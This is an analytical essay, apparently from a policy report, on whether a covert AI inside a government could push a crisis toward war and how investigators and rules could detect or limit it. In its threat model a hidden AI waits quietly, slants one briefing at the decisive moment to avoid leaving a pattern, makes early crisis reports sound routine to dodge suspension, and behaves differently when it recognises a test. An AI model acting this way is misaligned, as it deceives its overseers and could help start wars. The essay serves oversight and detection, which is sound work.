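A covert AI could wait for a suitable crisis rather than create one. At ICB's average rate, a new crisis begins somewhere about every ten weeks. However, the AI would need a severe crisis that involved the government using it, and its operators might discover or replace it first.

At three severe crises a decade, the average wait is more than three years. If discovery and replacement together remove a system at an average rate of once every ten years, there is a 75% chance that a severe crisis comes first. If they remove it once a year on average, the chance falls to 23%. (Both figures assume that crises and removals occur at random, at constant rates.)

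Operators might take a long time to discover a covert AI that behaves well while it waits, because it gives them little to find. But developers now release new models so often that a government could remove the AI by accident just by keeping its software up to date, unless the next version had the same aim.

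## Whether a small contribution to a war could be traced

If a hidden AI waited for a crisis and then pushed it only slightly toward war, the war would have many other causes. Investigators would find an old quarrel, mobilized armies, leaders under pressure and probably several honest mistakes. They might also identify the AI's contribution, depending on which records survived and how they decided what counts as a cause.

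### A cause as one part of a set

Mackie (1965), in *Causes and Conditions*, a philosophy article, imagines experts who conclude that a short circuit caused a house fire. The short circuit was not necessary for a fire, because an overturned oil stove could also have started one. It was not sufficient either, because the fire also needed flammable material nearby and no working sprinkler. But it was an indispensable part of a set of conditions that together were enough. Mackie calls such a cause an "inus condition", an *insufficient* but *necessary* part of a condition that is itself *unnecessary* but *sufficient*. A fire then happens if and only if

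(A and X) or Y,

where A is the short circuit, X is the rest of the set, and Y is any other set of conditions that would have been enough.

To blame a war on a slanted report, investigators have to show that the report was slanted, that the other conditions it needed to cause the war were in place, and that nothing else would have caused the war without it. They can usually document the conditions, such as armies at the border, a deadline and a minister inclined to believe the report. But a covert AI would try to hide the slanting, and a severe crisis offers many possible alternative causes, such as a general who would have attacked the next morning anyway. If one of those was enough to start the war, the war was overdetermined, meaning that it would have happened even without the report. The historian Paul Schroeder thought this was true of the First World War, and took the number of plausible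 explanations for it as a sign.

Mackie also points out that a question about causes is incomplete until we know which cases to compare. "What causes influenza?" can mean why people catch it at all, or why only some of those exposed to the virus do. Investigators could similarly ask why two countries were in a crisis, or why this crisis ended in war when most do not. A covert AI with only marginal influence would be part of the answer to the second question, so investigators who asked only the first would miss it.

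### Whether the trigger matters

In February 1965, after guerrillas attacked an American barracks at Pleiku in South Vietnam, President Johnson's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, urged sustained bombing of the North. He later compared incidents like Pleiku to streetcars, because he could count on another coming along. Many theories of war similarly hold that if the underlying causes are present, some incident will eventually trigger a war.

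The political scientist Richard Ned Lebow disagrees. He set out his argument in *Contingency, Catalysts, and International System Change* (2000) and developed it in a chapter of *Causal explanations, necessary conditions, and case studies* (2005), edited by Goertz and Levy. He argues that the assassination at Sarajevo was a cause of war in its own right, because few other incidents could have had the same effects. It removed the most influential opponent of war in Vienna, outraged two emperors and gave the German chancellor a cause that the Social Democrats would support. Lebow thinks that Austria-Hungary and Germany had largely separate reasons for risking war, which coincided for only about two years. The archduke might have survived if his car had kept to its planned route.

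William Thompson argued in reply, in "A Streetcar Named Sarajevo" (2003), that Europe had so many interacting rivalries by 1914 that something like the assassination was likely. Levy accepts much of Lebow's account but draws the opposite conclusion from it. He argues that if Germany would soon be too weak to fight Russia and France together, its leaders knew this and would have found another occasion for war. The earlier crises that Levy and Mulligan compared are a problem for the simplest streetcar view, because the great powers let several of them pass between 1905 and 1913. Levy answers that Germany's incentive to fight grew as its advantage shrank.

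This dispute affects how much an inquiry could learn by tracing a distortion. If Thompson and Levy are right, investigators might correctly find that a slanted report triggered the war, but a similar war might have begun a year later without the report. If Lebow is right, a small event can decide whether a war happens at all, even though historians may put most of the blame on alliances and arms races.

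### Testing whether a cause was necessary

A necessary condition for a war is something without which the war would not have happened. Goertz and Levy explain that researchers test claims of necessity by imagining the past with the supposed cause removed and as little else changed as possible. This "minimal rewrite" is easy to describe when the supposed cause is a misleading report, since one need only replace it with an accurate one, but it is hard to know what the report's reader would then have done.

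Levy lists five necessary conditions for the war that began in 1914, and two of them are mistaken beliefs. Germany assumed Britain would stay neutral at first, and the Russian foreign minister thought a partial mobilization would not lead to a general war. So a scholar can think war was likely and still hold that particular mistakes were necessary for the war that occurred. Levy nevertheless judges that miscalculations during the crisis had only modest effects compared with the leaders' incentives.

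Goertz and Levy also show that scholars assign blame partly by how tightly events are linked. They tend to blame an earlier event if it led almost automatically to the next, but if somebody still had a real choice, they see that choice as more important. A slanted briefing usually comes before a real choice by a human, so investigators would tend to blame the minister who made that choice, often with good reason.

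The test works poorly when several routes could have led to the same war. Some contributors to the volume prefer to ask how much a factor changed the odds of war.

### The probability of causation

The probability of causation is the share of an outcome's total probability that is due to one contributing factor. If the chance of war is *p*₀ without a distortion and *p*₁ with it, then

probability of causation = (*p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁.

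Suppose a distortion raises the chance of war from 20% to 22%. If war follows, the distortion accounts for 2/22 of its probability, or about 9%.

In 1,000 crises like this one, there would be about 200 wars without the distortion and 220 with it. If investigators concluded that each of the 220 wars would have happened anyway, they would be right ten times out of eleven. They would have good reason to blame other causes in every case, even though the distortion had caused 20 of the wars. The probability that the distortion caused any given war would pass 50% only if it more than doubled the risk.

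The 9% figure is correct only if the distortion never prevents a war. But in 1962, false reports of an American invasion made Khrushchev more willing to settle. A distortion could therefore cause many wars while raising the total only a little. If it caused 120 wars and prevented 100 others, the total would rise from 200 to 220, but the distortion would have caused 120 of those 220 wars, or 55%.

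Evidence about a particular decision can also change the probability of causation. If a diary showed that a minister had almost ruled out an attack before reading the false report, investigators might put the chance of war at 5% without the report and 50% with it. The probability of causation would then be 90%.

An inquiry would need documents to detect the distortion, because counting wars would not reveal it. By a standard statistical calculation, a study would need about 6,500 crises with the distortion and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 22% in the share that end in war. At five international crises a year, that would take some 2,600 years.

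### The Ems telegram of 1870

Documents can still leave the question open, as they do for a telegram that Otto von Bismarck, chancellor of the North German Confederation, edited in 1870. That year Spain offered its vacant throne to a prince related to King Wilhelm I of Prussia. France protested and the prince withdrew. The French ambassador, Vincent Benedetti, then approached Wilhelm at the spa town of Ems and asked him to promise never to approve such a candidacy again. Wilhelm refused. On 13 July an official, Heinrich Abeken, telegraphed an account to Bismarck in Berlin and left him to decide whether to tell the press.

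*Original and Edited Versions of the Ems Dispatch* prints the two texts together. In Abeken's telegram, the king decides not to see the French ambassador, Benedetti, again and sends an adjutant to explain that the prince has now confirmed the news Benedetti already had from Paris, so the king has nothing further to say. Bismarck cut this explanation. In his version, the king hears the French demand, "thereupon" refuses to receive the ambassador again, and sends word that he has nothing further to say. Bismarck also cut a harsher detail, the king's remark that he had refused "somewhat severely".

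In his memoirs (translated by GHDI, an online archive of German historical documents), Bismarck claimed that he had only cut words from Abeken's telegram, without adding or altering anything. This is not quite true, because his version opens by mentioning that the Spanish government had officially told France of the prince's withdrawal. Abeken's telegram doesn't include this detail, which makes the new demand look less reasonable. But Bismarck described the main effect of his cuts well. Abeken's text read like part of a continuing negotiation, while the shorter version made the matter look closed. He recalled telling his dinner guests, the war minister and the army's chief of staff, that the shorter version would be a "red rag" to the French.

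Bismarck sent his text to the newspapers and to Prussia's embassies that evening. According to *Ems Dispatch, Bismarck's Edited Version*, the French took it as proof that Wilhelm had rudely rejected a sincere attempt to end the dispute. The news agency Havas made things worse by leaving the word *Adjutant* in German. In Prussia this meant a high-ranking aide, but French readers took it for their own *adjudant*, a noncommissioned officer. Most French newspapers printed this version on 14 July, and crowds in Paris called for war. Benedetti knew what had happened, but the public read the telegram before he could give his account. France declared war on 19 July.

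The original text became public in November 1892, 22 years later, when Bismarck's successor, Leo von Caprivi, read it out in a speech. By then Bismarck had told an interviewer that he had brought on the war by falsifying the account. Caprivi denied this, pointing out that the king himself had refused to see Benedetti. The Spectator believed him, and suggested that Bismarck was accusing himself, "truly or falsely", to take credit for a successful war. Publishing the original therefore did not settle whether Bismarck's changes had brought on the war, and his confession was suspect because he stood to gain from it.

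Historians have disagreed ever since. Becker (2008), in *Franco-Prussian Conflict of 1870 and Bismarck's Concept of a "Provoked Defensive War"*, argues that Bismarck set out to make France attack first. Eberhard Kolb and Klaus Hildebrand hold that France "unleashed" the war. Others think Napoleon III had already decided to fight, in which case the telegram mattered little. Bismarck's own accounts don't agree well. Becker recounts in *„Provozierter Defensivkrieg“ 1870* (2011) that Bismarck told the historian Heinrich von Sybel in 1894 that he had always been certain of war with France but had wanted to put it off.

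Much of this disagreement is about *p*₀, the chance of war without the edited telegram. For illustration, if that chance was already 80% on the morning of 13 July and the telegram raised it to 90%, the probability of causation is only 11%. If the telegram raised it from 30% to 90%, the probability of causation is 67%. A historian can't determine which starting point is right just by having both versions of the telegram.

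It is also hard to say where Bismarck's contribution began. Count Eulenburg, the interior minister, dined with Bismarck the night before going to Ems, where he and Abeken advised the king not to see Benedetti again. Becker adds that Bismarck leaked a report by Prussia's ambassador in Paris, and calls the report a sort of second Ems dispatch. Becker also writes that the document Bismarck said he had shortened to make the first dispatch has never turned up in Prussian archives, although GHDI reproduces what it describes as Abeken's original coded telegram.

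### Catalytic war and deniability

Everyone knew in 1870 which government had issued the telegram. Cold War strategists worried that a third party might try to start a war between two others while hiding its role. Herman Kahn's *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) lists such a "catalytic war" as one of four ways a nuclear war might begin, alongside accident, miscalculation and deliberate choice. A third country might, for example, explode a nuclear weapon in an American city and hope that Washington would blame Moscow. Few countries had such a weapon, and the plan would fail if Washington waited to find out who had used it.

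James Johnson argues that AI makes it easier to start a catalytic war, in which a third party provokes two others into fighting. The third party might now need only a convincing fake, corrupted data or access to a rival's warning network, so a small state or even a terrorist group could attempt it. His cases mainly involve people using AI as a tool. A covert AI with its own aim would be harder to find in one respect, because it would already be working inside one of the two governments, while officials who suspected a trick would probably look abroad first.

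Research on covert action suggests that an operation need not be well hidden to be useful. In "Grey is the New Black" (2018), Rory Cormac and Richard Aldrich argue that "plausible deniability", a government's ability to convincingly deny its part in an operation, has often been a fiction, because outsiders frequently guess who is responsible. Governments still benefit from "implausible deniability", because they can use an open secret to send a message while leaving enough doubt to make a response difficult.

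Much of this would not apply to a covert AI. A government can survive being suspected, because it is hard to punish and its rivals want proof before they act, but operators can withdraw software on suspicion alone. A covert AI also gains nothing from an open secret, so it has to stay hidden from the people who use it. Their embarrassment might help it do so, because a ministry whose software had helped cause a war would have a strong motive not to investigate closely. The NSA released its historian's study of the Gulf of Tonkin errors more than 41 years after the air strikes, even though those errors were honest mistakes by people who had since left.

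### What software leaves behind

Software can be much easier to investigate than Bismarck's dinner table. Computers can record exactly what a model received and wrote, and investigators can run it again. To reconstruct one night's briefing, an inquiry would need:

- a copy of the model version that ran that night, with its settings
- the instructions and every document it received, including any it looked up for itself and any it left out of the summary
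- the summary as the model wrote it, and any changes that staff made afterward
- the times at which the system received each document and delivered the summary, and at which officials opened it
- a record of what else those officials had read or heard before they decided.

With the first two items, investigators could give the same model the same documents hundreds of times, a kind of test that no historian of 1914 or 1870 can run. A model often words its answer differently on each run, so one repeat would show little. But if the model slanted the summary in only 10% of runs, 30 runs would have a 96% chance of producing at least one slanted summary. Investigators could also swap the names of the two countries, or ask another developer's model to summarize the same documents, and compare the results.

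An exact rerun also avoids a common problem with safety tests, which is that a model may behave well when it recognizes that it is being tested. If the model receives exactly what it received on the night of the crisis, it cannot distinguish the rerun from the real event. This requires complete records, because a different date, a missing file or a database that no longer responds could reveal that it is a rerun.

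Repeated small biases also form a pattern. If an honest system puts offers of talks on the second page half the time and a covert AI does so 60% of the time, investigators would need about 385 summaries from each system to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A busy ministry might produce that many in a few months. Detecting this difference is far easier than detecting one in the number of wars. A covert AI could avoid leaving a pattern by slanting a single summary at the critical moment. Then only an exact rerun would be likely to expose it.

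Finding a slant would not establish a hidden aim. A model might put offers of talks on the second page because it learned that order from its training data, or because somebody had told it to begin with military movements. A rerun also would not show that the slant caused the war. An inquiry could give the two versions of a summary to separate groups of officials and compare their decisions, but it would again need about 6,500 people in each group to detect a shift from 20% to 22%.

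Classified systems probably do not keep everything on the list. American intelligence agencies require analysts to cite their sources in finished reports, and they keep audit records of who opened which files, partly to catch leakers. These citations and records would help establish what officials had read, but they might not include a model's instructions, the documents it left out or the exact version running. Little is publicly known about whether agencies save that information. The evidence may also be divided, with the ministry holding the documents and the developer holding the model.

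These records would survive only if somebody decided to save them before anyone suspected a problem, because developers replace models often and storing every input to a secret system creates another target for spies. Even paper records of much simpler events have disappeared. The Vietnamese text behind the most important mistranslation of 1964 is missing, as is the telegram that turned a few shots on the Danube into a battle in 1914.

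## Limits on AI advice and intelligence work during a crisis

Limits on what AI may do inside a government could help before a war starts, while good records help investigators only afterward. Several limits exist, but most concern the decision to launch nuclear weapons. They don't settle whether software may translate intercepts, write summaries or rank options for a leader before that decision.

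### What the existing rules cover

The main American law is *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, part of the annual defense act that became law in December 2024. In it, Congress declared that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards in three respects: how the weapons function, how officers confirm that an order comes from the command authorities, and the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. All three would remain intact if a president ordered an attack because of a false summary, as long as the order was genuine and officers carried it out themselves.

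In the same section, Congress also described AI as an opportunity to strengthen early-warning networks. Encode's *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, a statement from an advocacy group that helped develop the provision, confirms that the policy allows AI in those networks. This may be sensible, since the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* points out that AI could give leaders more time by processing satellite and radar data quickly. But officers have very little time to check a false warning, so a covert AI in that role could do a lot of harm.

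On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons," according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the two countries had never made this statement before (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting*, 2024). The statement does not define human control, and it does not restrict advice from AI, because a leader who accepts that advice still makes the decision.

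Until June 2026, American agencies worked under broader rules, which the Biden administration issued in a framework alongside the Executive Office of the President's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024). The rules prohibited any system that would automate the deployment of nuclear weapons, as Stars and Stripes (2024) reported. Two of the prohibitions also affected intelligence work. Agencies had to keep a human in the loop for actions critical to informing or carrying out a president's nuclear decision, and they could not circulate intelligence reports based solely on AI output without warning the reader. The second rule came unusually close to regulating AI-written briefings, but an agency could easily satisfy it by adding a warning label or by having an analyst contribute something so that the report no longer came solely from AI.

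President Trump rescinded the memorandum and its guidance on 5 June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The public text of the replacement has no specific rule for nuclear decisions or crises. Trump instructed agencies to give national security staff the most advanced models "without delay", and promised that the tools would be available "when they matter most". He also required testing and made commanders and agency heads accountable for lawful use. EPIC, a privacy group, complains in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* that agencies got little guidance on how to respect people's rights. Trump ordered a new policy on AI in national security systems and a classified annex within 90 days, so there may be limits the public cannot read.

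The new memorandum requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable or materially change a system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, former NSA official Vinh Nguyen connects this requirement to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to drop contractual limits on using its model in lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Neither limit concerned briefings. The requirement has a good reason behind it, because a company that could switch off a government's software during a war would have enormous power over that government. But a developer that found a hidden aim in its own model during a crisis would have to persuade officials to give the model up, possibly when they felt they needed it most.

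The UN General Assembly came closer to naming the problem in *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a resolution on nuclear command systems. In the preamble, member states expressed concern about "induced distortions in decision-making environments" and misleading AI output. In the main paragraphs, the Assembly demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, and urged nuclear powers to declare that these systems would not initiate decisions on their own. The resolution is not binding, and those systems usually do not include the software that prepares a defense minister's morning summary.

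The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea were among the nine that voted against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026) notes that no nuclear weapons state voted in favor.

Britain and France have made a stronger promise, which the Assembly quoted, to keep human control and involvement in all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions about nuclear weapons. "Informing" could cover intelligence summaries, but a government could claim to have kept its promise if an analyst approved each summary with a click.

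SIPRI (2025), a Swedish peace research institute, found that no governance framework specifically covered AI and nuclear weapons, and that existing initiatives mainly sought to ensure human control over nuclear decisions. This is still largely true. In October 2026 an Indian delegate told the UN that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans" (News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026)). On 4 December the parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons went further by warning about AI in early-warning systems. All nine nuclear-armed countries had boycotted their conference, according to The Straits Times' *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*.

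The US Congress could still add rules. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported progress in committee in July, and in October the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* called for safeguards in the next defense act. But War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight* reports that Senate Democrats blocked their chamber's version of that act in July to protest the war with Iran, and that it had not advanced when Congress adjourned for the midterm elections.

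### Proposals for briefings, translation and warning

No government or major research institute appears to have proposed a ban on AI advice that would take effect when a crisis begins. To enforce one, a government would need to be able to switch its AI systems off. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026) describes a draft code under which the company's models must accept shutdown and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training. The code would make AI systems easier to suspend, but a covert AI is by definition one whose training did not work as its developers intended, so it might not follow the code.

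Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, does not assume that the training works. The Next Web's *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks* (October 2026) reports his view that companies should treat an advanced model like any powerful insider who might err or be compromised, and that an authorized person should always be able to stop it mid-task. Nadella was talking about businesses, but intelligence agencies have long experience with untrustworthy insiders. They limit what each employee can see, and after catching a spy they review everything that person wrote. They could treat a suspect model the same way. In a crisis, though, being able to stop a model helps little unless somebody already has a reason to stop it.

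Other measures would leave the AI running and check its work. One would require a named person to read the original source of any claim that might justify using force. Nobody seems to have proposed exactly this for crisis briefings, and AI-written claims about an enemy's intentions may have no similar protection. The Pentagon does have a comparable rule for software. Under guidance that took effect in September, developers must treat AI-generated code as "unverified input", and a human must approve any AI-generated change to a function that affects security or safety (MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*).

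Such a rule might have helped on 4 August 1964, when a second linguist with the Vietnamese text could have questioned whether the North Vietnamese had lost two ships or two comrades. But the rule would not catch an omission, because nobody would be told to read a report that the summary left out.

A person could catch omissions by reading a random sample of the reports the AI discarded. If the AI left out 300 reports, 20 of them for a bad reason, someone who read 30 at random would have about an 89% chance of finding at least one of the 20. If only one important report was wrongly left out among the 300, the chance of finding it would be 10%. Sampling is therefore a good way to detect a system that slants its summaries every night, but it works poorly against one that waits for the right moment.

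The Pentagon's software rule also requires teams to keep a record of the models, versions and significant datasets they use. A similar record for briefings could help during a crisis as well as after it, if a second team were allowed to rerun a summary the same night.

The idea of an independent team is much older than AI. After Egypt and Syria surprised Israel in October 1973, the Agranat Commission, which investigated the failure, recommended that the government stop relying on military intelligence alone for its assessments. Military intelligence also set up a small unit to argue against the prevailing view. A modern version might give the same documents to a model from another developer and to a few analysts who work without AI. Trump's June memorandum calls for buying models from several vendors, mainly so that no single company becomes indispensable. Agencies could also use these models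 to check each other, but only if they compared the models' answers. The analysts would still be needed because models trained on overlapping data may make the same errors.

Delay is another option. Ernest Moniz, a former US energy secretary, and Sam Nunn, a former senator, have urged the United States and Russia to give their leaders more time for nuclear decisions (*The Return of Doomsday*, 2019). They were mainly concerned about false warnings, but waiting can also help with conventional retaliation. The United States lost only a morning by searching for wreckage in the Gulf of Tonkin in September 1964, because the destroyers were safe and the targets in North Vietnam would still be there afterward. An officer with a missile approaching can't wait that long, and a general in a mobilization race will argue that a day's delay could lose the war.

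Direct lines between leaders offer a check that does not depend on either side's intelligence reports. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after delays in communication during the Cuban missile crisis. Biden and Xi affirmed the need to keep their militaries talking, including their theater commanders, and Sullivan said this was the most effective way to avert a mistake or miscalculation. On the original hotline, each side wrote in its own language and the receiver translated. If AI now did that work, a covert AI could slant the messages meant to correct its earlier distortions. Requiring people to translate messages between leaders would add little work, since there are few of them, and the rule could apply all year.

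### When a suspension would begin

Someone has to decide when a rule for crises takes effect. Heads of government are the obvious choice, but they may recognize a crisis late or have reasons not to declare one. In October 1962, Kennedy kept the discovery of the missiles secret for six days. If he had publicly suspended a system on the 16th, he would have given the secret away. Nasser sent his army into the Sinai within about a day of receiving the Soviet warning, so a declaration after that would have come too late to affect the most important step.

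The AI could influence when a suspension begins. Leaders often use the same summaries that a suspension is meant to protect to decide whether they are in a crisis. A covert AI trying to avoid suspension could make the first reports sound routine, and its operators would see only an unhurried tone.

An automatic trigger would be harder to manipulate. A suspension could begin whenever a government raises the alert level of its forces, calls up reservists or loses an aircraft to another country's fire, all of which officials would notice without software. But a trigger that takes effect in the early days of a crisis will also take effect in many disputes that come to nothing. A country with as many commitments as the United States could spend much of the year under emergency rules, and officials would then start granting exceptions.

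A suspension could also frighten the other side. If Chinese officers learned that American analysts had suddenly gone back to working by hand, they might think Washington was protecting itself against a cyberattack it expected to provoke. Governments could reduce this danger by announcing the rule in advance and practicing it in quiet periods.

### What it would cost

Suspending AI would take tools away from people just as they had more reports to read. Even an imperfect translation program might have helped the small, overworked NSA team that handled the Tonkin intercepts. A program could also have caught some of the agency's mistakes, such as its suggestion that the attackers came from a base too far away for torpedo boats to have arrived in time.

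Analysts who have relied on AI for years may also do worse without it than analysts who never had it. The best evidence comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) studied Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find growths that can turn into cancer. Doctors found such growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of those they did without it afterward. The study was observational, so something else may explain part of the drop. Still, a government that plans to switch off AI in a crisis would be wise to have its analysts practise working without it beforehand.

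A rough calculation shows how small the benefits of AI would need to be to outweigh the danger of a hidden aim. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a government's AI has a harmful aim, and that such an AI would raise the probability of war in a severe crisis by two percentage points. Suspending it would prevent an average increase of 0.04 points. If an honest system lowers the probability of war by more than about that much, or one war in roughly 2,500 severe crises, suspension does more harm than good. (The inputs are illustrative, as before.)

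On these numbers, the fear of a covert AI is a weak reason for a general suspension. Honest errors, like the one about the Chinese ship's cargo, may be a stronger reason. Nobody has good evidence on whether the honest systems now in use make war more or less likely in a crisis, and the effect probably varies by task.

This favors narrowing the use of AI over ending it. A person who reads the language can check a translation in minutes, but nobody can check a forecast of what an enemy will do tomorrow until the day arrives. Models in the nuclear decision benchmark also often gave different answers when asked the same question about whether to escalate. A government could keep AI for searching, translating and looking for contradictions, and stop using it to estimate intentions or rank military options. A covert AI could still do harm by choosing what to find, but it would have to influence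 decisions through documents that people could read for themselves.

### If rivals do not follow

Military officers may object that a rival would keep its AI and act faster, and they could not easily check whether the rival had kept it. Satellite images can be used to count missile silos, but not to tell whether a person or an AI wrote a briefing. Countries may also have no way to verify human control of each other's nuclear weapons, according to the Federation of American Scientists proposal. The Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) describes the same rivalry and uneven commitments as limits on the UN resolution.

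Diplomacy on military AI has been slow. The first UN meeting devoted to the subject took place in Geneva in June 2026 (Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*). The United States had voted against the resolution that authorized the meeting, after supporting a similar text in 2024. Its delegation warned of "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology" (Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*).

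The objection is strong for weapons that must react in seconds, such as missile defenses, but much weaker for briefings. A country may become less safe if it destroys its missiles while a rival keeps building them, but it benefits from checking its own intelligence more carefully whatever the rival does. The checks may slow its decisions, which could matter in a few cases, but leaders had at least several hours in most of the crises since 1914. The rival would benefit too, since it also wants to avoid an attack based on a mistake.

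Some measures, such as hotlines and agreements to report accidents, need the cooperation of another government. In 2021 Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre suggested an agreement on incidents involving autonomous military systems, modeled on the 1972 US-Soviet agreement that set rules for encounters between the two navies. Their proposal would suit ships and aircraft better than intelligence reports.

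Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, has proposed a broader "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, November 2026) announced that Britain would seek the compact during its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies. None of these subjects is specific to crises, but disclosure of incidents could help if governments agreed to include military mistakes. Other defense ministries could then learn from a case like the Chinese ship without waiting months for a news report. The G20 includes six of the nine nuclear-armed states, but not Pakistan, Israel or North Korea. Pakistan and Israel have both fought other countries since the beginning of 2025.
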